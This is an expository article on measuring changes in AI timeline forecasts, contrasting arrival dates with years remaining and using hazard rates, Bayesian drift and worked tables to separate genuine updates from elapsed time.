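# Arrival Dates and Years Remaining: Two Measures of Change in AI Timeline Forecasts

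## Two ways to state when AI will arrive

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will first reach a stated level of capability. Forecasters give it either as a calendar date ("2050") or as a number of years from the day of the forecast ("thirty years from now"). The two forms are equivalent on that day, but if the forecaster makes a new forecast some years later, it can give a later arrival date and still leave fewer years remaining, because time has passed since the first forecast.

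The word "timeline" can refer to either an arrival date or the years remaining. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, use it for the dates experts forecast, which have moved from mid-century towards the near term. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, defines AI timelines as how long it will be before AI has truly transformative effects on the world. The usual verbs, "lengthen" and "shorten", suit a length of time, but people also apply them to dates.

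### Milestone, distribution, median

Every timeline needs a milestone, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Sarma and colleagues take AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the research group AI Impacts has used in its surveys of AI researchers since 2016. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) define HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and they tell respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

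The HLMI label is older than that definition. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used it for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a lower bar. Two HLMI dates can therefore differ even when nobody has changed their mind. Sarma and colleagues also note that some forecasts concern the first system with a capability, others its wide deployment, and others its measurable effect on society. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045 may both be correct. Comparing forecasts by arrival date or years remaining works only when they refer to the same milestone.

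Few forecasters are confident in a single year, so a careful timeline is a probability distribution over arrival dates. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of reaching the milestone, here 2034. "Arrival date" without further qualification means this median.

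Other summaries of the same distribution can give very different dates. Ord describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. The average is later still because the distribution has a long tail of late dates, which have no limit, while no date can be earlier than the present. A forecaster who gives "never" more than a 50% chance has no median arrival date, and so no figure for years remaining.

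Ord objects to single numbers because almost everyone who hears "four years" will understand something like three to five. His warning is fair, and it applies equally to "2030". People nonetheless follow the median over time. For example, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tracks the forecasts of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland from 2018 to 2026 by their median arrival date for AGI.

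### The identity between the two measures

Write t for the date of the forecast, D for the arrival date and R for the years remaining. Then

R = D − t

and between any two forecasts the changes follow the same subtraction:

change in R = change in D − time elapsed.

Take an invented forecaster who says 2050 in 2020 and 2053 in 2026.

| | Forecast date (t) | Arrival date (D) | Years remaining (R) |
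|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
| Second forecast | 2026 | 2053 | 27 |
| Change | +6 | +3 | −3 |

Commentators could defensibly report that this forecaster's timelines have either lengthened or shortened. The predicted date moved three years later, but six years passed between the two forecasts, so the expected wait fell from 30 years to 27.

The two measures conflict only when the forecast date moves later by less than the time elapsed between forecasts. The arrival date is then later, but fewer years remain. The timeline has shortened on both measures if the date moves earlier, and lengthened on both if it moves later by more than the time elapsed.

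Even when both measures change in the same direction, the sizes of the changes always differ by the time elapsed between the forecasts. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes its aggregate HLMI forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016, down from 45 years to 37, although the forecast date moved only from 2061 to 2059. Someone who took "eight years shorter" to mean that the date had moved eight years earlier would overstate the revision fourfold.

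Authors often switch between the measures within a sentence. Ord gives his median for transformative AI as 2038 and his 80% interval as 3 to 100 years. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that, as of February 2026, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, down from a median of 50 years. To compare the two Metaculus figures, a reader has to know when the earlier forecast was made.

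The identity holds for the median and for every other percentile, such as the 10% and 90% dates, because converting dates to years remaining only relabels the axis and doesn't change the shape of the distribution.

### Slope, and a chart with three reference lines

The slope of a series of forecasts is the number of years by which the arrival date moves per year of elapsed time. The invented forecaster's date moved three years in six, a slope of 0.5. Put into the identity, this gives

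change in R = (slope − 1) × time elapsed

which for the example is −0.5 × 6, or −3 as before.

A chart can show each forecast as a dot, with the forecast date on the horizontal axis and the arrival date on the vertical axis, both in calendar years and on the same scale. The invented forecaster has dots at (2020, 2050) and (2026, 2053).

A horizontal line on this chart shows a forecast whose arrival date stays fixed. For example, someone might predict in 2020, 2026 and 2040 that AI will arrive in 2050. The line has a slope of 0, and the years remaining fall by one each year.

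A forecaster who always expects AI to be thirty years away will predict 2050 in 2020, 2056 in 2026 and 2070 in 2040. On a graph of predicted arrival date against forecast date, these predictions form a line with a slope of 1.

The chart also has a line of arrival, where the forecast date equals the arrival date (2020 across and 2020 up, for example). A dot on the line means "now", and a dot below it means that the milestone is already in the past. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, in which 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, which places it on or below the line. The chart shows both measures, because a dot's height on the vertical axis gives the arrival date, D, and its vertical distance from the line of arrival gives the years remaining, R.

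The fixed-date line meets the line of arrival in 2050, when the forecast either comes true or fails. The fixed-distance line runs parallel to the line of arrival and never meets it. A track with a slope between 0 and 1 meets it later than the first forecast implied, after a wait equal to the initial years remaining divided by (1 − slope). If the hypothetical forecaster, who predicted 2050 in 2020, kept moving the date half a year later each year, the track would meet the line of arrival after 30 ÷ 0.5 = 60 years, in 2080.

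A forecaster's median should drift somewhat later when time passes with no arrival and no other news, so the horizontal line doesn't quite show what a forecaster who has learnt nothing would predict.

Analysts also estimate slopes from forecasts by different people. Müller and Bostrom remark that AI predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead no matter when one asks. Sarma and colleagues report a similar "moving horizon" of roughly 15 to 25 years, though they caution that the finding rests on a limited dataset. Both claims amount to a slope of 1 for the group. That slope could hold even if no individual had ever revised a date, since people who join the debate later may name later years.

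### The same choice with probabilities

Forecasters can also estimate the probability that AI will arrive by a given time, rather than the time by which that probability reaches 50%. The given time can be either a date or a distance from the present. A fixed-year probability is the chance that AI arrives by a named year, such as 2040. A fixed-window probability is the chance that it arrives within a set number of years after the question is asked, such as 20.

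Those two examples are equivalent in 2020, but in 2026 "by 2040" leaves only 14 years, while "within 20 years" extends to 2046. Suppose that, in each forecast, the invented forecaster gives every future year the same chance of arrival, provided that the milestone has not arrived earlier. In 2020, a median of 30 years implies a 37% chance of arrival within 20 years, which means by 2040. In 2026, a median of 27 years implies about a 30% chance by 2040 and about a 40% chance within 20 years. The forecaster has, without contradiction, become less confident of arrival by 2040 and more confident of arrival within 20 years.

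Published forecasts sometimes keep the probability fixed and change the year. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution) as a median of 2052 with a 15% chance by 2036. Her update two years later had a median of 2040 with a 15% chance by 2030. Because the 15% applies to a different year in each forecast, working out how much her probability for 2036 rose would require more of the later distribution than these two points.

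Despite its name, the "fixed-years framing" used by Grace and colleagues usually asks for the chance of a milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years, which makes its questions fixed-window questions. Their alternative framing fixes the probabilities at 10%, 50% and 90% and asks how many years until each is reached. Both framings ask about years from the present, and Grace and colleagues then convert the answers into calendar dates. Müller and Bostrom collected dates directly by asking "By what year". They also describe an older poll, published by the AI researcher Donald Michie in 1973, that asked for a number of years.

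The way a survey phrases the question affects the forecast, although in principle one distribution determines all of these answers. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports an aggregate HLMI forecast of 29 years from respondents who gave years and 46 years from those who gave probabilities. A comparison over time therefore has to use the same question format and the same milestone.

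### Which question each measure answers

Years remaining measures how long people have to prepare. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), calls the estimated date of HLMI a key question because it determines how much time society, regulators and developers have to solve safety problems, which is a reason to care about years remaining. The time people think they have also affects what they recommend. Sarma and colleagues cite policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

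When Ord considers whether to write another book, he uses only a fixed five-year window. He estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to real influence, and that the chance of transformative AI within the next five years is about 1 in 5. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value he would otherwise have expected from it. If he faced the same decision in 2031, he would need a new five-year probability, because the old one covered only the years to 2031.

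Some preparation, though, depends on the arrival date. Elections come on fixed dates, so a planner who wants to know which administration will be in office when AI arrives needs a forecast in calendar years. Ord reads Kokotajlo's distribution as a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term and 35% during the next.

Readers also need the arrival date to compare forecasts from different years. "Thirty years away" in 2020 sounds more distant than "27 years away" in 2026, but it means 2050 rather than 2053. Scoring a forecast requires the date too. If the milestone arrived in 2051, the invented forecaster's first answer would have been one year too early and the second two years too late, but nobody could calculate either error from "30" and "27" without knowing when the forecaster gave them.

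Forecasts made on the same day rank in the same order whether they are stated as arrival dates or as years remaining. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a 2026 survey on when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster (a forecaster with a strong record on past questions) 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. Subtracting the survey date from each answer gives the years remaining without changing the order of the answers or the gaps between them.

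## How a forecast should move when nothing has arrived

A forecaster who moves an arrival date from 2050 to 2053 may have changed their mind, or may only have noticed that some years went by without AI arriving. To tell which, we need to know the expected drift, which is how far the date would have moved if the only news were that AI had not yet arrived.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year since, this person has learned only how much effort goes into the field and that nobody has built AGI. Without the updates on effort, any change in this person's forecast would be pure drift.

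The isolation matters because anyone who follows the field also sees whether AGI seems to be getting closer. A year without visible progress is separate evidence that could push their date back further. The isolated forecaster gets no evidence about progress either way.

### Ruling out the early years

A forecast made in 2020 gives some probability to every later period, including the 2020s. If 2030 comes with no arrival, the forecaster has to remove the probability assigned to the 2020s and scale up the rest in proportion.

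Let t now count the years since the first forecast, and let F(t) be the chance, as first forecast, that the milestone arrives within t years. A median 30 years away means F(30) = 0.5. After t years with no arrival, the chance that it comes by some later time x is

(F(x) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

The top line is the probability that the first forecast gave to the period between t and x. The bottom line is all the probability that remains. The new median, m, is the x that makes this fraction one half:

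F(m) − F(t) = ½ (1 − F(t))

F(m) = (1 + F(t)) / 2

Published percentiles often give enough information to apply this. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. If 2034 passes with no AGI and no other news, F(t) is 0.5, so F(m) is 0.75 and the new median is 2045, eleven years later than before, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about anything.

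### The rate of drift

The same rule gives the speed at which the median moves. Write S(t) = 1 − F(t) for the chance of no arrival in the first t years. Since F(m) = (1 + F(t))/2, it follows that

S(m) = ½ S(t)

Write f(t) for the probability per year that the first forecast places at time t. The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per year that the milestone arrives at t, given that it has not arrived before:

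h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

Now let a little more time pass. Differentiating F(m) = (1 + F(t))/2 with respect to t gives

f(m) × dm/dt = ½ f(t)

Each year that passes without an arrival removes f(t) of probability from the early side of the distribution. The median then has to move later until half that amount has crossed from the late side, which makes the two sides equal again. The more probability there is close to the median, the less far it has to move.

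By the definition of the hazard rate, f(t) = h(t)S(t) and f(m) = h(m)S(m). Substituting these gives

h(m) S(m) × dm/dt = ½ h(t) S(t)

S(m) equals ½ S(t), so the two cancel, leaving

dm/dt = h(t) / h(m)

If a forecaster's only news is that AI has not yet arrived, the median date should move later at a rate equal to the current hazard divided by the hazard at the median. The years remaining should change at a rate equal to that ratio minus one. The same formula holds for any other percentile, such as the 10% or 90% date, with the hazard at that date in place of the hazard at the median.

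A hazard rate can't be negative, so the slope can't be either. Time alone therefore never moves a median earlier. When a forecaster moves a date earlier, something else has changed, such as the evidence, the method or the definition of the milestone.

When AGI has not arrived, a forecast's median date should stay fixed only while the current hazard (the chance of arrival per year, given that AGI has not yet arrived) is zero. For example, someone who was certain in 2020 that AGI could not arrive before 2030 would learn nothing from reaching 2030 without it, and should keep the same date. The number of years remaining should stay fixed when the current hazard equals the hazard at the median date, but most forecasts meet neither condition.

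### Three forecasts with the same median

Three invented forecasters in 2020 all give a median of 2050, but they spread their probability differently.

- With a rising hazard, the chance of no arrival after t years is 2^(−(t/30)²). Statisticians call this a Weibull distribution with shape 2. Its hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to elapsed time.
- With a constant hazard, the chance is 2^(−t/30), an exponential distribution. Arrival has a chance of about 2.3% in each year that begins without it.
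- With a falling hazard, the chance is 30/(30 + t). The hazard starts at 3.3% a year and drops to half that by 2050.

For each curve, setting S(m) equal to half of S(t) gives the new median, m. In the rising case, m² = t² + 30², so after ten years m is the square root of 1,000, or about 31.6. The constant case gives m = t + 30, and the falling case gives m = 2t + 30. The figures in this table are an original calculation from the three curves and don't come from any published forecast.

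| Hazard | Chance of arrival by 2030, as forecast in 2020 | Median in 2020 | Median in 2030, if nothing has arrived | Date moves later by | Years remaining in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 7% | 2050 | 2051.6 | 1.6 years | 21.6 |
| Constant | 21% | 2050 | 2060 | 10 years | 30 |
| Falling | 25% | 2050 | 2070 | 20 years | 40 |

Over the same ten years, all three forecasters have learnt only that AI has not yet arrived. One has barely moved the predicted arrival date, while another has moved it by twenty years. The expected number of years remaining has fallen for one forecaster, stayed the same for another and risen for the third.

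The median moves so little in the rising case because the forecaster gave the 2020s little probability. Ten years without an arrival rule out only 7% of the probability, and the median moves later until it has covered half of that, just under 4 percentage points. Each year around 2050 holds about 2.3 points, so the median shifts by 1.6 years.

In the constant case, a forecaster always says AI is thirty years away, so they name 2050 in 2020 and 2080 in 2050. This is consistent, because they learn nothing about the years ahead from a year in which AI doesn't arrive. A later section covers whether AI researchers have always put AI about twenty years away, and whether they had good reason to.

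The spread of a forecast can change along with its median. For the rising hazard, the gap between the 10% date and the 90% date narrows from 43 years to 40 over the ten years. It stays at 95 years for the constant hazard and widens from 267 years to 356 for the falling one. A reader asked AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make its forecast for automated coding less uncertain. The group replied that uncertainty should shrink on average, but could easily grow if timelines came to look longer, because the probability would then spread over more years in the right tail.

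### Why the drift is not bias

One objection is that if the constant-hazard forecaster already knows that next year's answer will be 2051, they should say 2051 now, because a forecast that will predictably be revised upwards looks biased.

The forecaster doesn't know that next year's answer will be 2051, though, because AI might arrive in the meantime. The forecast will probably move to 2051, but if AI does arrive, which is unlikely, it will move much earlier. If the forecast is the mean arrival date, the two revisions balance exactly on average.

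One year of the exponential case shows the balance. A median of 30 years and a constant hazard give a mean wait of 43.3 years. After one year there are two possibilities:

- With a probability of 97.7%, nothing has arrived, and the mean date moves one year later.
- With a probability of 2.3%, the milestone has arrived, on average halfway through the year, and the mean date has moved 42.8 years earlier.

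The expected move later is 0.977 × 1, or 0.98 years, and the expected move earlier is 0.0228 × 42.8, also 0.98 years. The two cancel, so the forecast's expected future value, by the forecaster's own probabilities, equals its present value. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

People debate AI timelines only in histories where AGI has not yet arrived. Observers still waiting for AGI in 2030 therefore see only the case in which the forecast date moved later, and not the balancing case in which AGI arrived earlier. For these observers, the date given by a sound forecast moves steadily later.

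The median does not have the martingale property. In the same example, it starts at 30 years from the first forecast, and its expected value after a year is 30.3 years from that same date. The mean can also be infinite, as it is for the falling-hazard curve, which has so much probability in its tail, and for any forecast that allows some chance of "never".

The chance of arrival by a fixed year avoids these difficulties, so it is a cleaner test. The constant-hazard forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2050. This falls to 48.8% after an empty year and rises to 100% after an arrival. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 0.977 × 48.8% + 2.3% × 100% = 50%, the same as the original forecast. The underlying probabilities do not change on average, so the small expected move in the median comes from how a median summarises a distribution.

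The same point holds across many forecasts. Suppose an institute correctly forecasts 1,000 unrelated technologies, each with a constant hazard and a median arrival 30 years away. After 30 years, about 500 have arrived, and the institute still gives a median of 30 years for the rest. After 60 years, it gives the same median for the roughly 250 that remain. A critic who looked only at those 250 would see 60 years of postponed dates, even though the full set of forecasts was accurate throughout.

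### Falling hazard: learning that the problem is hard

The falling curve in the table is a special case of the model in Davidson's report. Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He treats each year of AI research as a trial that might have produced AGI, with the same unknown chance of success every time.

The oldest method for such problems is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible value of the unknown chance as equally likely at the start. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the following year and about a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejects the result because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within the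 first ten.

His generalised rule replaces this with two adjustable numbers. The chance of success on the next trial becomes

1 / (N + n/v)

where 1/N is the chance on the very first trial, and v, the number of "virtual successes", sets how firmly the forecaster holds to that starting estimate. A higher v means that failures reduce the chance more slowly. If N is 31 and v is 1, the chance of failing t times in a row is 30/31 × 31/32 × 32/33 and so on, which collapses to 30/(30 + t). That is the falling-hazard curve.

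In this model, the true yearly chance of AGI stays the same, but the forecaster is unsure what it is, and each year without AGI makes the higher values less believable. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) give figures for this in a note reprinted with the online transcript of *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994). If AI had a 10% chance of arriving every year, the probability of 56 years without it would be only 0.3%. If the yearly chance were 1%, 56 years without AI would be unsurprising. Such a run also provides almost no evidence for distinguishing an expected wait of 200 years from one of two million.

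Doubt about the hazard rate therefore makes the forecast date recede faster than time passes. When the yearly chance of arrival is small, Davidson's rule implies a slope of about 2^(1/v), though he does not state this figure himself. The slope is 2 with one virtual success and 4 with half of one. With ten it is 1.07, close to the slope for a constant hazard.

Davidson prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1, based on what he considers a reasonable reaction to failure. If someone starts with a 1/100 chance of success per year and then sees 100 years of failure, a v of 0.1 cuts the chance to 1/1,100, which Davidson finds far too large a reaction. A v of 10 cuts it only to 1/110, which he finds too small. A v of 1 halves it to 1/200. He says openly that this is a judgement about intuitions, but his preferred range implies that the median date moves two to four years later with each year of failure.

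Davidson's central estimate for the first-trial chance is 1/300, with v at 1. This implies a median arrival date of 2255 for a forecast made in 1956 and 2383 for one made in 2020, a delay of 128 years. Over the same period, the chance of AGI within the next 16 years falls only from 5.1% to 4.2%. A median so far out in the tail moves a long way in response to a small amount of evidence. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it won't come soon. A very low probability of AGI by 2036 has to rest mainly on having thought, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

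### Rising hazard: more effort, or more steps

A calendar year is an odd unit for a trial, since AI research in 2020 involved far more people and computing power than in 1956. Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, or a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. The hazard per year is then the chance per trial multiplied by the number of trials in that year.

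This hazard rises only if growth in the number of researchers speeds up enough to outweigh the fall in the chance per trial, where each 1% increase in researchers is one trial. If the number of researchers grows at a steady percentage rate, the number of trials per year is constant, so the yearly chance falls as failures accumulate.

With Davidson's assumptions about computing power, the same model can give a rising or a falling hazard, depending on the forecast of spending. Those assumptions imply an average of about 64 trials a year from 1956 to 2020. For 2020 to 2036, the average rises to about 92 a year if the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 billion, but falls to about 48 if it costs only $100 million. These averages are calculated from his inputs.

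The choice of unit also changes his central estimate for AGI by 2036, from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. The last estimate is higher partly because he gives half the weight to a much later starting date, which discards most of the failures.

Problems that need several steps also produce rising hazards. Davidson tried models in which researchers must complete a sequence of tasks to reach AGI. The chance of success on the next trial starts very low, because nobody can finish the last step before the earlier ones. It then climbs to a peak and slowly declines. The expected slope is close to zero in the early years and above 1 once the hazard is past its peak and the forecaster begins to suspect that the remaining steps are hard.

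This makes it hard to say which curve fits a field that is already decades old. Davidson found that after a few decades the sequential models agreed with his simpler ones to within a factor of two, since the sequential models contain no information about how many steps remain. Someone who believes researchers can see the remaining steps and are completing them has reason to expect a rising hazard, but that belief depends on evidence about progress, which the isolated forecaster doesn't have.

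The same contrast appears in an online discussion, *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011). One commenter distinguished a constant hazard, suitable if AI could come at any time, from one that starts low, rises and then levels off. Another modelled AI as requiring five successive breakthroughs, each with its own constant hazard, which together would take an average of 50 years from 2000.

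Setting aside the 10% chance of "never" that the second commenter included, the median arrival date starts at about 2047 if five steps are needed. If nothing has arrived by 2030, it moves to about 2052. If a single breakthrough with the same average total wait would be enough, the median starts at 2035, and reaching 2030 without an arrival moves it to 2065.

### Searches that may never succeed

So far we have assumed that the milestone will eventually arrive. Falk and colleagues studied the case where it might not, using the example of searching a desk for a letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in one of the desk's eight drawers, each equally likely, and a 20% chance that it is elsewhere. The searcher opens the drawers one by one and keeps finding nothing.

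Two probabilities matter here, and Falk and colleagues call them the long-term and short-term hope functions. The long-term one is the chance that the letter is in the desk at all. The short-term one is the chance that it is in the next drawer, which is the hazard rate under another name. With n drawers, an initial chance L₀ and i empty drawers so far, Bayes' rule gives

long-term hope = (n − i)L₀ / (n − iL₀)

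short-term hope = L₀ / (n − iL₀)

| Empty drawers | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Each empty drawer makes the searcher less confident that the letter is in the desk at all. It also leaves fewer drawers where the letter could be, so the searcher grows more confident that it is in the next one.

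If each drawer stands for a year, the example becomes an AI timeline with a 20% chance of "never". The median starts at the fifth drawer. It reaches the seventh after four failures and the eighth and last after six, a slope of half a drawer per failure. After the seventh failure, the letter is more likely than not to be somewhere else, so the median no longer exists. A median arrival date can therefore move slowly later for a long time and then cease to exist, all without any news.

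How soon that happens depends on how concentrated the forecast was. A commenter on *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* applied the hope function to a 90% belief that AI will come between 2000 and 2100. If every year is equally likely and AI has not yet arrived, the chance that it ever will is still above 80% in 2050 and falls to 47% by 2090. If the forecast instead clusters around 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years, the chance is about 82% in 2050 but 17% by 2070. The commenter concluded that AI's failure to appear should weaken a belief in AI only slightly, unless the believer had been highly confident that it would arrive early.

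The rise in short-term hope depends on never searching the same drawer twice. Falk and colleagues also consider a searcher who forgets which drawers they have opened, and for this searcher both kinds of hope fall. The same happens to a forecaster who has some doubt that AI is possible but thinks it has a constant hazard if it is. Each year without AI strengthens the doubt, so the overall hazard falls and the median date moves later by more than a year per year.

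People find these problems hard. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students versions of the desk problem and an equivalent one about waiting for a late-night bus that may have stopped running. Only 12 students recognized that long-term hope falls while short-term hope rises, and nobody calculated a correct set of numbers. In about two thirds of the answers, students assumed that one of the two probabilities stays constant. One student, for example, wrote "and that's it!" after giving the chance of the letter being in the desk as 80%.

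Holding an arrival date fixed can also be a mistake. Suppose a forecaster gave a 50% chance of AI by 2050, including some chance that it would arrive in the 2020s. If it has not arrived by 2030 and there is no other news, the forecaster should now give less than 50% for 2050, because the 2020s have been ruled out.

Students did better when the researchers redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, to show where the missing 20% was. In a group of 109 students, 44% then answered the long-term question correctly and 67% the short-term one, but none of them went on to solve the bus problem.

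## Separating new information from elapsed time

An analyst who knows the expected drift can subtract it from the change in a forecast. The remainder is the genuine update, the part of the change that isn't due to elapsed time.

### The correction

The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the whole distribution behind the earlier forecast, not only its median.
2. Remove the probability it gave to the years before the later forecast, and scale up the rest to 100%.
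3. Find the median of what is left. This is the baseline, the date the forecaster would now give if the only news were that nothing had arrived.
4. Subtract the baseline from the later forecast. A negative result means that the forecaster has moved towards earlier arrival.

Suppose a forecaster gives a median arrival date of 2050 when asked in 2020, and 2052 when asked in 2030. If the hazard is constant, the first forecast gave a 20.6% probability of arrival in the 2020s and 79.4% to later dates. Half of 79.4% is 39.7%, so if the forecaster had learned only that AI hadn't arrived by 2030, the new median would be the date by which the first forecast reached 20.6 + 39.7 = 60.3%, which is 2060. The forecaster said 2052, so other new information moved the median eight years earlier, even though the stated date moved two years later.

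The other two curves from the previous section have different baselines, so the same pair of forecasts gives different updates.

| Hazard | Baseline in 2030 | Forecast in 2030 | Genuine update | Chance of arrival by 2052 under the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 2051.6 | 2052 | 0.4 years later | 51% |
| Constant | 2060 | 2052 | 8 years earlier | 40% |
| Falling | 2070 | 2052 | 18 years earlier | 35% |

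Depending on the curve, this forecaster has either learnt almost nothing or become much more optimistic about early arrival, and the dates 2050 and 2052 alone are not enough to tell which.

The last column measures the update in probability instead of years. In 2030 the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2052, so the update is 10 percentage points in the constant-hazard case and 15 in the falling-hazard case. In years, the second update looks more than twice as large as the first, because the falling-hazard curve spreads later probability over so many years that a modest change in belief moves the median a long way.

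The subtraction doesn't show why a forecaster departed from the baseline. If someone with a constant hazard forecasts 2050 in both 2020 and 2030, their genuine update is ten years toward an earlier arrival. They may have seen a decade of encouraging progress, or they may never have revisited the forecast.

Medical statisticians make the same correction for patients who have survived for some time since their original prognosis. *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies* (2020) replaces the original survival probabilities with probabilities conditional on being alive at the new date. When the original model may not hold over the whole period, it suggests "landmarking", or building a new model from the patients still alive. AI forecasters can't use landmarking because they are forecasting a single arrival and have no group of survivors to study.

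Most real forecasts mix the effects of elapsed time and new information. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that separates them. In it, improvements to AI software arrive at random times, and each one shortens the expected wait for the next. The process ends in an "explosion", when capability in the model becomes infinite. In one illustration, each improvement doubles capability, the first is expected after 4.5 months, and the explosion is on average 19 months away.

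Until an improvement arrives, the expected time remaining stays at 19 months, so the forecast date moves one month later each month. When the first improvement comes, the expected time remaining drops to 14.5 months and the forecast date jumps 4.5 months earlier. The average wait for that improvement is also 4.5 months, so the two changes in the forecast date cancel on average. The forecaster in this model knows all the parameters, which no real forecaster does. Li and colleagues say their numbers are not empirical forecasts.

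### Limits from the two simple measures

Even without the whole curve, the change in date and the change in years remaining can narrow down the genuine update. As derived earlier, the median drifts at a rate equal to the current hazard divided by the hazard at the median. If the hazard is constant or rising, the hazard at the median is at least as high as the current one, so the rate lies between 0 and 1. Over any period, the drift is then somewhere between zero and the time elapsed. Subtracting it from the change in date gives

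change in R ≤ genuine update ≤ change in D

where R is the years remaining and D is the arrival date. For the invented pair, R changes by −8 and D by +2. The rising-hazard update of +0.4 falls between them, and the constant-hazard update of −8 equals the change in R.

With a falling hazard, the median drifts later by more than the time elapsed. The update due to new information is therefore further towards earlier arrival than either measure indicates. In the example, it is −18.

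The upper limit holds for every curve, because time alone never moves a median earlier. So if a forecaster names an earlier date than before, the genuine update is towards earlier arrival. If the years remaining have grown, the update is towards later arrival, as long as the hazard isn't falling. When the slope is between 0 and 1, the date is later but fewer years remain, and even the direction of the update depends on the curve.

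The condition about falling hazards is needed because a timeline can lengthen on both measures even when new information moved the forecast earlier. Suppose the falling-hazard forecaster had said 2065 in 2030. The date would have moved 15 years later, and the years remaining would have risen from 30 to 35. But the baseline is 2070, so new information would have moved the forecast five years earlier. Falling hazards also occur outside AI. *Statistical Inference for inter-arrival times of extreme events in bursty time series* (2018) fits a falling hazard to extreme events that come in bursts, where a longer wait since the last event makes a longer wait for the next one more likely.

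The two limits differ by the time elapsed, so the correction is small when forecasts are made close together. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between two surveys held a year apart. Unless the hazard is falling, that implies an update of between 13 and 14 years, ignoring any change in who answered. In the same footnote, they say Metaculus estimates shifted from 50 years to five. That 45-year drop is a change in years remaining, so it includes whatever time passed between the two forecasts. Comparing it with the 13 years would compare the largest possible update in one case with the smallest in the other.

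### Fixed-year probabilities

Tracking the chance of arrival by a named year avoids the use of medians, but the results still need to be corrected for elapsed time. The constant-hazard forecaster gives a 37% chance of arrival by 2040 when asked in 2020, and about 21% when asked in 2030, because ten of the twenty years have passed. If the question is about "the next 20 years", this forecaster answers 37% both times.

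The next table gives both probabilities for all three curves, again assuming no news except that nothing has arrived.

| Hazard | Chance by 2040, asked in 2020 | Chance by 2040, asked in 2030 | Chance within 20 years, asked in 2020 | Chance within 20 years, asked in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 27% | 21% | 27% | 46% |
| Constant | 37% | 21% | 37% | 37% |
| Falling | 40% | 20% | 40% | 33% |

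Without news, the fixed-year probability falls as years pass if the forecast gave those years some chance of arrival. The fixed-window probability can rise, fall or stay level, depending on how the hazard changes over time.

The previous section's conditional formula, (F(x) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)), gives the baseline for a fixed-year probability, where x is the named year and t is the date of the later forecast. In the constant case, the baseline is (37.0 − 20.6) / 79.4, or 20.6%. If the forecaster gives 30% in 2030, the stated probability has fallen by 7 points since 2020, but the update from new information is a rise of about 9 points.

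The fixed-year comparison needs only two points on the earlier curve, F(x) and F(t), whereas the baseline median depends on the shape of the curve further out. If a forecaster has published both points, the fixed-year comparison is safer.

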